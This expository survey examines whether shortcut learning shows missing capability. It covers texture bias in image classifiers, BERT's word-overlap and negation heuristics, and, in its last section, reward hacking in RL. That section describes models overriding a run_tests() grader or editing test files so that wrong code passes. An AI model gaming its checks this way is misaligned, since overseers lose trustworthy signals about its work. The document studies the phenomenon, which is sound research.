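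A BagNet cannot recognise objects by their overall shape and could not learn to, since no training data could teach it to compare distant parts of an image. The rats likewise could not have learned to see the colours of the paint. Saying that ResNet-50 cannot recognise objects by shape, based on the same collapse in accuracy on repainted images, would have been at least largely wrong. Two networks can use the same kind of shortcut on the same photographs and differ greatly in what they could learn without it.

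The control also limits what we can conclude from the ResNet-50 result. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which are large enough to contain an eye or a beak, scored 48.9% on repainted images, so repainting evidently leaves much usable information in small patches. ResNet-50 outscored this BagNet by 6.5 points on ordinary images and by 30.1 points on repainted ones. The larger lead suggests that ResNet-50 learned to use more than small patches, but it may have learned large parts or combinations of parts rather than the whole outline.

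### What the ordinary network already contained

The retraining experiment does not show how much the original ResNet-50 had learned about shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) examined what networks trained on ordinary ImageNet had learned about shape by freezing them and fitting a linear classifier to their internal features, much as in last-layer retraining. The test used the images with conflicting shape and texture.

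Their ResNet-50 gave the shape's label for only 16.3% of these images. The linear classifier, using features from near the end of the same network, identified the shape for 66.2% of them, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Shape was easier to recover (77.9%) than texture (65.6%) from the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an older CNN, although AlexNet also usually answered with the texture.

The features therefore contained a good deal of information about shape that had little effect on the network's answers. This does not show that the network could already recognise shapes, because these features still form a coarse map of the image and the new classifier could have partly combined the parts itself. Accuracy for shape fell once ResNet-50 had averaged that map into a single list of numbers.

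Hermann and colleagues also asked whether texture is easier than shape for a CNN to learn. They trained networks on images of a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter faster and from fewer examples. A built-in preference for easy features could therefore explain the texture bias only if something about ImageNet training makes texture easier to learn than shape.

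One cause of the preference for texture was random cropping, a routine step in preparing training images. The crops can cover as little as 8% of the picture, so they often cut off an object's outline but leave plenty of texture. With larger crops, added blur, noise and colour distortion, and longer training, ResNet-50's share of shape choices rose from 19.5% to 62.2% without repainted images. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, counting only the first guess, fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

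### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original reading. They find three faults in the test with conflicting cues:

- The "texture" taken from an image also carries colour and pieces of outline.
- It covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image.
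- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on unaltered images.

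| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training much reduces the dependence.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a network could lose more accuracy under shuffling than under smoothing because shuffling leaves less useful information, whatever the network relies on. They estimated the damage from how well the categories could still be separated using a fixed set of hand-designed image features, then compared blurring with warping at equal damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that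 the networks rely more on texture after all. This result is not conclusive, because it depends on those features and on the two alterations they chose.

Another problem is that the original score is a ratio. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. It reports a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50 using cleaner images and a different scoring method, compared with 0.77 on the original test. Researchers have started to word their claims to allow for this. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that its networks' preference shifted towards shape, and explicitly avoids calling this a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

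This criticism matters most when the rise in shape choices from 22% to 81% is used as evidence of ability. The retrained ResNet-50 may have become better at recognizing shapes, or only worse at recognizing textures. Its 79.0% accuracy on repainted images is much better evidence that it learned something.

The dispute leaves the comparison with BagNets largely unaffected. Small patches contain both texture and local shape, so BagNets can use either, yet they fell far behind on repainted images. If Burgert and colleagues are right, "texture" is the wrong name for the shortcut, but a network's use of small-scale cues is still weak evidence of what its architecture could learn.

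Their results also complicate the idea of an intended solution. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when photographs were divided into a 3 × 3 grid and the squares were rearranged. People, like networks, evidently do not need the overall outline to recognize objects in ordinary photographs, so a good score on those photographs does not show that either can use it.

### Did the retrained network learn overall shape?

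In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested sensitivity to overall structure with sets of three images. One was a photograph, and the other two had the same local patterns in a scrambled arrangement. The task was to pick the odd one out, so guessing would score 33%. People scored 85.5%, an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%, and one trained on Stylized-ImageNet 52.6%.

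Wen and colleagues suggest that training a network partly on repainted images taught it a different shortcut. When they mapped which pixels mattered most to the network, the map often highlighted one small feature that survives repainting, such as an owl's eye.

They also trained a ResNet-50 to put scrambled images into classes of their own. It scored 98.6% on the odd-one-out test, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. The architecture can evidently learn to detect this kind of disruption, although some of the gain may come from detecting traces left by the scrambling.

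Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a test that is harder to pass with local cues. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both animals, and guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Training on repainted images greatly increased the share of shape choices on the older test but made little or no difference on this one.

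The best networks, which approached human performance, were vision transformers, a newer design that can compare distant parts of an image directly. The design alone was not enough to reach that level. Doshi and colleagues compared two transformers of the same type and size, one trained on labelled images and the other trained to match images with text. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, but on the anagrams the first scored 23.6% and the second 77.8%.

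## Word-overlap and negation cues in two language tests

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was first trained to fill in missing words in a very large body of text. Researchers then trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on labelled examples of a particular task. BERT could therefore have learned grammar in the first stage, then learned a shortcut during fine-tuning that didn't use that grammar.

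BERT scored well on two tests of language understanding, but researchers traced much of its success on both to shortcuts. On one test, a few hundred extra training examples partly fixed the problem. On the other, BERT's accuracy fell to chance once the shortcut no longer worked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that BERT lacked the intended capability.

### Matching words instead of reading sentences

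In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, a standard dataset for this task with about 393,000 training pairs. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT labelled 84% of new pairs correctly.

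McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judged entailment partly by checking for shared words. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But it will also wrongly judge that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

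Training on MNLI does little to discourage the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care", so a model could label those pairs correctly with a second crude rule about negation.

To find out whether models used the rule, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but the hypothesis follows from it in only half of the pairs. The templates target three versions of the shortcut, which differ in what the hypothesis takes from the premise. The table gives BERT's accuracy and an example where each version fails.

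| What the hypothesis reuses | Example where the shortcut fails | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premise's words, in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

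HANS counts "contradiction" and "neutral" as the same answer, so guessing would score 50%. A model that applies the shortcut would be expected to score far below that on the non-entailed pairs. People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors don't show that pattern. Crowdworkers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

BERT got every pair wrong that only swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy and colleagues doubted that this meant BERT could not tell who did what to whom, because the same version of BERT had done well on earlier tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which requires finding the subject. They thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on a dataset as small as MNLI had erased that knowledge.

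They then added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data and retrained BERT and three other models. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS. Of the other models, ESIM reads the words of a sentence in order, while DA (Decomposable Attention) has no information about word order. Before the change, both got 1% of the non-entailed pairs in the table's first category right. Afterwards, ESIM got 100% right and DA got 26%.

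As with ResNet-50 and the BagNets, two models failed almost identically, but only one had an architecture that could learn the task. However, 30,000 examples are enough to teach a model the templates themselves, so BERT's perfect score does not show that it already had the relevant grammar.

### Missing grammar or a missed connection

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, propose two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Under the *Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis*, pretraining never gave BERT the necessary grammatical information. Under the *Missed Connection Hypothesis*, BERT extracts that information but does not use it for inference, because so few examples in MNLI show why it matters.

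The hypotheses make different predictions about retraining. If BERT lacks the grammar, it has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, which should take many examples and transfer poorly to other constructions. If it has learned the grammar but not how to apply it to inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others too.

Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and the object. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the second sentence as not entailed by the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the MNLI training set and fine-tuned BERT on it. They repeated this 15 times for each size.

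Without the extra pairs, BERT averaged 28% over 100 runs on the non-entailed pairs in the first category of HANS. (McCoy and colleagues' 16% came from a single model.) The average rose to 46% with 101 extra pairs, 71% with 405 (about 0.1% of the training set) and 73% with 1,215. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

Adding pairs with scrambled words and random labels did not help, so the gain required pairs that carried information about grammar, and weakening the link between shared words and entailment was not enough.

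BERT's accuracy on subject–object swaps rose from 19% to 100%, as expected, since the added pairs trained it on those swaps. Its improvement on other constructions is better evidence. For example, BERT became much better at recognising that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists".

But part of the gain came from BERT predicting "entailment" less often, which would raise accuracy on non-entailed pairs even if BERT had learned no grammar. The table therefore also shows accuracy on entailed pairs with the same construction, and the average of the entailed and non-entailed accuracies, before and after adding 1,215 swapped pairs.

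| Construction | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("the judge behind the manager") | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clauses ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Conjunctions ("the presidents and the tourists") | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 73.5% |
| Passives ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40% |

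For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, the gain is large even after allowing for the change in how often BERT answered "entailment", which is good evidence for a missed connection. For conjunctions the gain is smaller, and for passives the average fell. The other two HANS categories improved little. The average for unbroken runs of words, for example, rose only from 52% to 54%.

Min and colleagues accept that the first hypothesis may be right about passives. BERT learned the passive templates when McCoy and colleagues trained it on them directly, so it could learn passives in at least that narrow sense, but a few hundred subject–object swaps weren't enough to bring out the ability.

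Unlike Kirichenko and colleagues with the bird classifiers, Min and colleagues did not train a network from scratch on the same data for comparison. Their evidence that the examples did not teach the grammar is the small number of examples and the transfer to other constructions.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of repair into a general procedure. They start with a model that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a *challenge set*, a test designed to expose a weakness. They fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples, then measure its accuracy on new examples from both tests. The procedure resembles last-layer retraining, but the extra training is not limited to the last layer.

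They distinguish three outcomes:

1. **The gap closes.** The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked the examples it needed.
2. **Neither score changes.** Liu and colleagues read this as a real weakness of the model.
3. **Accuracy on the original test falls**, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two sets of data reward different behaviour, perhaps because one contains a shortcut that the other does not.

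"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tests two models, ESIM and DA (decomposable attention), on five challenge sets made from MNLI, a dataset for judging whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis, or does neither. One set adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which reduces its word overlap with the premise without changing the answer. Another adds "and false is not true", because models tended to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On both sets, fine-tuning ESIM on 100 challenge examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy on the challenge set.

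The test with misspelled words had the second outcome. Neither model improved much, and a version of ESIM that took individual letters as input did no better. More examples might still have taught the models to handle misspellings.

The third outcome appeared on a challenge set about numbers, where models had to judge, for instance, whether 350 pounds of cement is less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model had learned arithmetic from so few examples, and found a simpler explanation. In 35% of the pairs the hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs were labeled "neutral". Three simple rules based on cues like this scored over 80%.

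### When the extra examples contain a shortcut

So a model can pass after inoculation because it has learned a new shortcut from the added examples. Liu and colleagues found another likely case in a reading test with a misleading sentence added to each passage. After training on 400 of the altered examples, a model called BiDAF had closed about 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered tests. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model could have learned to ignore the end of the passage.

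Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) pressed this objection in *Diversify Your Datasets*, arguing that inoculation cannot distinguish learning a skill from learning one dataset's peculiarities when the training and test examples come from the same source. Their remedy was to vary the two sets deliberately.

Rozen and colleagues generated sentence pairs about quantities, such as "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" and the same sentence with "more than 2 years". BERT started at 40% accuracy and did well after training on about 10,000 examples. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, this would point to a gap in MNLI. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which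 pairs of numbers go together.

BERT did better with sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The non-entailed hypotheses left out the thing given, so a promise to lend Italy some land became a promise to lend Italy. Before the extra training, BERT correctly labeled nearly all of the entailed pairs but only 2% of the non-entailed ones, much as it did on HANS. With up to 4,000 extra examples, it correctly labeled about 90% of the non-entailed pairs. It generalized to verbs that were not in the extra examples, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones.

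The best reply to the objection is therefore to test on constructions that the added examples do not contain. McCoy and colleagues did some of this. They added most of the HANS templates to the training data, left out six at a time, and tested on those six. On kinds of non-entailed pair that it had not trained on, BERT got at least 84% right for seven of the 15 kinds, but less than 20% for five. The improvement also carried over partly to a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Accuracy on the short non-entailed examples rose from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%.

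Min and colleagues' results partly pass this test. All of their added pairs swap two nouns and carry the label "not entailed", so BERT could have learned a new shortcut, that swapped nouns mean "not entailed". This would explain why accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 67%, because "The authors were supported by the tourists" does entail "The tourists supported the authors", with the nouns swapped. But it cannot explain why accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on conjunctions, where the nouns stay in order. For example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists". BERT probably learned both the new shortcut and some of the intended capability.

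A later experiment reversed models' tendency to favor one answer. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, but answered "non-entailment" for about 87% when they also received a formal description of each sentence's meaning. Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so a model that answers "non-entailment" this often can get at most 63% right overall, even though it may score very well on the non-entailed half.

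### The word "not" in argument comprehension

The second test, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, requires more than grammar. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible *warrants*, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. The model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The other warrant would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

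In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for untrained people. This surprised Niven and Kao (2019, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*) because the questions depend on facts about the world that nobody had given the model. They looked for words that appeared more often in correct warrants than in wrong ones, and "not" was the strongest such cue.

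In 64% of the questions, only one of the two warrants contained "not". Choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. A model that used this rule where it applied and guessed elsewhere would score about 57% (0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50%). In the test questions alone, the rule was right only 52% of the time, so "not" by itself would have been almost useless there. Niven and Kao found weaker signals in other common words, such as "is" and "do", and in phrases such as "will not" and "cannot". BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and seemed to have learned when to use other cues instead.

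To measure how much such cues could explain, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to judge, yet BERT's best run still scored 71%. Adding the reasons raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims raised it by two. They treat these gains as accounting for the remaining six points of BERT's best score on the full input. This sum is rather loose because it uses only the best runs, and adding reasons or claims lowered the median score.

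Their stronger evidence comes from balancing the test. They copied each question, negated the claim and made the other warrant the correct one. In the copy of the Google question, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word that points to the right warrant in the original points to the wrong one in the copy, so a model that uses only the warrants scores 50%.

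On the balanced test, BERT's best run scored 53% and its median run 50.5%. Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

### What the fall to chance proves

The paper first reported that BERT had trained on balanced questions too, which would have made this a test of whether it could learn the task without the shortcut. In a correction, Niven and Kao explain that BERT had actually trained on the original questions, plus copies with the two warrants in the opposite order. Those copies leave the link between "not" and the right answer intact.

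BERT, like the networks in Dominoes, was trained with the shortcut available and tested without it. The result shows that BERT relied on cues that the balancing removed. It is also good evidence that the trained model could not do the task, since the altered questions were in the same format as the old ones and very similar to them. But it does not show whether BERT could have learned the task from training data without the shortcut.

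Niven and Kao also trained BERT on balanced questions, and it then scored above chance. They attribute this to cues that the balancing had not removed, found in combinations of claims and warrants. They may well be right, but in that case the experiment supports no conclusion about whether BERT could learn the task.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, gives better evidence of a failure to learn. Its neural models did no better than guessing on the original test when their training data included copies of questions with opposite claims. However, those models were much simpler than BERT, and Niven and Kao report that the paper suggested the near-identical questions might have been too hard for them.

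The original training set also had only 1,210 questions, and in 5 of 20 runs BERT did not learn to answer even those reliably. With so few examples, a model needs to have most of the skill already, including facts such as what a search engine is. One can conclude at most that this model did not learn the task from this data. To show that BERT lacked any elicitable ability, one would want an experiment like Min and colleagues', with added training examples of one kind of argument and a test on another. The claim that language models cannot follow arguments would require testing many more models, with more training data and several ways of asking the question.

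### Later models on inference and argument

BERT still fails HANS after ordinary fine-tuning. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracy of 52.4% overall and 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs in the first category. Its method finds shortcuts in the training data and discourages the model from relying on them. This raised the scores to 63.8% and 54.3%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point.

Newer models learn from far more text, and researchers usually just give them the question in a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on HANS and four other inference tests. Most results were poor without solved examples. One example improved accuracy significantly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Adding examples to a prompt doesn't change the model, so the scores without examples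 had understated what the models could do.

Larger models generally did better on HANS. The researchers found almost no HANS questions in the training text they checked, so memorised answers probably don't explain the scores. They trained a small model on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and it never rose above chance. A finished model of the same size did better, so they infer that the ability appears late in training.

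The shortcut persists, at least in smaller models. According to *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models above, scores 98.9% on entailed HANS pairs and 42.3% on non-entailed pairs when prompted. It is biased in the same direction as BERT, but much less strongly. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models generally did worse on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words. The same shortcut could explain this, but paraphrases with fewer shared words may just be harder.

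By 2026, models did well on inference tests without training on them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B scores 88.9% on MNLI, slightly above the 87.8% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. On Adversarial NLI, whose questions people wrote to fool earlier models, Qwen scores 75.2% and Grok 4.7 scores 77.9%, compared with 56.1% for a larger RoBERTa. The scoring methods differ slightly between models, but not enough to explain a gap of about 20 points.

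*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) is a close recent equivalent for argument comprehension. It generates chains in which each new argument attacks the previous one. If a witness makes a statement and a second witness says the first is unreliable, the statement no longer stands. If a third witness discredits the second, the statement stands again. The main argument stands only when the number of arguments is odd.

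A model that always accepts the main argument gets every odd chain right and every even chain wrong. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o came close to this pattern. It did fairly well on odd chains of up to 25 arguments and poorly on even chains of four or more, though it handled chains of two correctly. Testing it only on odd chains would have made it look like a good reasoner. o1-preview, which OpenAI released the same year and trained to reason before answering, solved every chain of both kinds, so GPT-4o's failures on even chains don't show that language models in general cannot follow a long argument.

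## Reinforcement learning on coding problems with and without a loophole

The classifiers and language models above learned from fixed sets of labelled examples. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces its own attempts at a task, an automatic grader scores each attempt (the score is called a reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A shortcut can do more damage here because it changes the examples the model learns from. If a coding model always uses the shortcut, it produces no more solutions to learn from, whereas a classifier that relies on grass is still trained on photographs with cows in them.

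The most direct way to measure the damage a shortcut does is to train the same model with and without it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a coding environment that makes this possible. The paired comparison below comes from their first set of runs, published in December 2025.

### A grader that the model can overwrite

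The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. It trained on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. One problem asks for the median of two sorted lists. The researchers had removed every problem that the model already solved in all 16 attempts.

In the version with the loophole, each prompt ended with a note that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The environment defined this function with the real test cases. But if the model's code also defined a function called run_tests, the new definition replaced the original, and the solution was graded on the model's own tests. The model was not told that this was possible. In the version without the loophole, the solution was always graded on the real tests, and run_tests() did not appear in the prompt.

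An attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and 3 more for passing the tests. A correct answer therefore earned 3.5, as did a wrong answer with a successful override. A wrong answer that ran without one earned 0.5.

The researchers counted an answer as reward hacking only if it passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones. They put correct answers that also overrode the grader in a separate category. Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, and was repeated three times with different random seeds. They then tested the models on 113 new problems, changing the name of the grading function so that a model could not succeed by always writing "run_tests".

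### Hacking and solving after training

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained with the loophole, the model learned to hack in every run within about 80 to 100 steps. At the end, 79% of answers were hacks and another 14% were correct but also overrode the grader, so the model tried to override it in about 93% of them. Some of its replacement functions were empty, while others checked only the easy examples from the problem statement or printed the results without checking them. The model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

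The model might have thought that it was supposed to write the tests. When the researchers tried a prompt explaining that the function checks test cases and raises an error if one fails, the hacking rate was only about 21%. This was a single run, but it suggests that confusion about the function's purpose explains some of the 79%. The confusion can't explain all of it, since the untrained model read the same prompt and almost never wrote such a function.

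The researchers measured solving separately, using problems without the loophole. The base model solved about 12% of the test problems. Training without the loophole raised that share, and in Wong and colleagues' later, longer runs the trained model solved far more than the base model. So the 79% hacking rate is a poor guide to what Qwen3-4B can learn from these problems.

It is also a poor guide to what the hacking model could do at the time. By definition, every answer counted as a hack contains code that fails the real tests. The base model already failed about 88% of the time, so most of the hacks probably replaced answers that would have failed anyway. A better measure is the share of answers overriding the grader that also contain a working solution, which was 14 out of 93, or about 15%. This is close to the base model's solve rate, so knowing that this model had overridden the grader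 would give an observer very little information about whether its code worked.

The same figures limit how much ability the hacking model could have lost. With the loophole open, between 14% and 21% of its answers were correct, depending on how many of the remaining 7% were correct. On average, then, it solved problems at least about as often as the base model, which solved about 12%. The small difference is not evidence of a gain, because the prompts differed slightly and the 12% is approximate.

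### How GRPO scores an attempt

The training method was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem with each other. For each attempt it computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to its size.

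Suppose that one of 16 attempts at a hard problem hacks successfully and the other 15 fail, and that all the code runs. The rewards are 3.5 once and 0.5 fifteen times:

- The mean is (3.5 + 15 × 0.5) ÷ 16 = 0.6875.
- The hack is 3.5 − 0.6875 = 2.8125 above the mean.
- The standard deviation is 3 × √(1/16 × 15/16) = 0.726.
- The hack's advantage is 2.8125 ÷ 0.726 = 3.87.

Now take an easier problem, where 12 attempts are correct, one hacks and three fail. Thirteen attempts get 3.5 and three get 0.5:

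- The mean is (13 × 3.5 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 16 = 2.9375.
- The hack is 3.5 − 2.9375 = 0.5625 above the mean.
- The standard deviation is 3 × √(13/16 × 3/16) = 1.171.
- The hack's advantage is 0.5625 ÷ 1.171 = 0.48.

The same hack with the same reward gets about eight times as much reinforcement on the hard problem as on the easier one. On the easier problem, the hack and each correct solution have an advantage of 0.48, for a total of 5.8 for solving and 0.48 for hacking. On the hard problem, only the hack has a positive advantage.

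If k of n attempts get the full reward, each of those k attempts has an advantage of √((n − k) ÷ k). The 3 points for passing cancel out, so a larger reward for passing would not change the balance.

| Attempts with full reward, out of 16 | Advantage of each | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 13 | 0.48 | −2.08 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures |

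### When hacking takes over

A rate of 0.09% is about one answer in 1,100. With 256 attempts per step, the untrained model would try an override about once every four steps, or 18 times in the first 80 steps. These attempts are rare, but an override that succeeds when all the other attempts fail gets an advantage near the top of the table. Overrides are also easy to reuse, because the same few lines of code can override the grader on every LeetCode problem, whereas a correct solution to one problem is rarely much help with the next.

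In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when this happens. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, most of them with the same 992 problems, loophole and reward. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Unlike the December researchers, they also count a correct answer as a hack if it comes with a function that weakens the tests.

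How often a model hacked before training did not determine the onset of hacking during training. Some models that started with a higher rate took longer to reach the onset. When Deng and colleagues kept the starting model fixed but changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts per problem, the onset shifted substantially. It also varied between repeats of the same recipe. These runs began with identical ability, so the step at which a model turns to hacking can't be a simple measure of its ability.

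More attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, presumably because a rare hack is more likely to turn up. If 0.09% of attempts are hacks, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.4% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 5.6% chance.

The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Putting easy problems first, as teachers usually do, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct solutions are rarer and compete less with the hacks. The advantage calculation would predict this. They also designed four orders to delay hacking, picked with the help of a simulator. With these, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the model wrote slightly more correct, hack-free code before then.

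The simulator also provides some evidence for this explanation. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, and how a reward for one attempt changes these probabilities for other problems. After being fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model, it predicted the median onset for eight new recipes with the 4B model, with an average error of 11.3%.

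The overall difficulty of the training set matters too. Wong and colleagues found that hacking took over in all of their runs on the hard problems but in only 60% of their runs on an easier set, where it also happened about 70 steps later. Difficulty and cheating are similarly linked in models that have finished training, but during training, difficulty affects what the model learns to do.

### Why the skill stops improving

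Once nearly every attempt overrides the grader, GRPO provides almost no training signal for programming. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem successfully override the grader, and two of them also contain a correct solution. All 16 get a reward of 3.5, so every advantage is zero. This resembles gradient starvation in the classifiers.

The effect here can go further than starvation, because the reward does nothing to preserve the skill that the model started with. Suppose that 14 attempts override the grader and two honest attempts fail. Each override then has an advantage of √(2 ÷ 14), or 0.38, whether or not the code that comes with it works. Training therefore makes broken code more likely when it comes with an override, and makes honest attempts less likely.

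Toward the end of some of the December runs, outright hacks increasingly replaced correct answers with an override. The researchers describe this as the model un-learning to give a correct response at all. Training on a shortcut had also damaged existing features in some of the bird classifiers.

If a model starts giving fewer correct answers while the loophole is open, it may have lost the ability to solve the problems, or it may still have the ability but have stopped using it because the reward no longer depends on solving them. Retesting the model with the loophole closed, then briefly retraining it if it fails, would help to tell these apart.

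### A number puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the competition between solving and hacking in a simpler task in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each exactly once, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 3. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target or the numbers, or by making the test always report success. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle.

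Of eight models trained this way with GRPO, two learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzle even though the loophole was open throughout. So a loophole does not always prevent a model from improving at the intended skill, at least over a training run of this length.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that hacked, did so in about 60% of its final answers. It always changed the target to match an expression it could work out. This is at least consistent with a model that can do arithmetic but struggles to find the right combination.

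Khalifa and colleagues then gave models that had resisted hacking worked examples before reinforcement learning. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 examples that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these (roughly 190) were cheats. Several of the models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of its answers, so it solved at most 4% of the puzzles.

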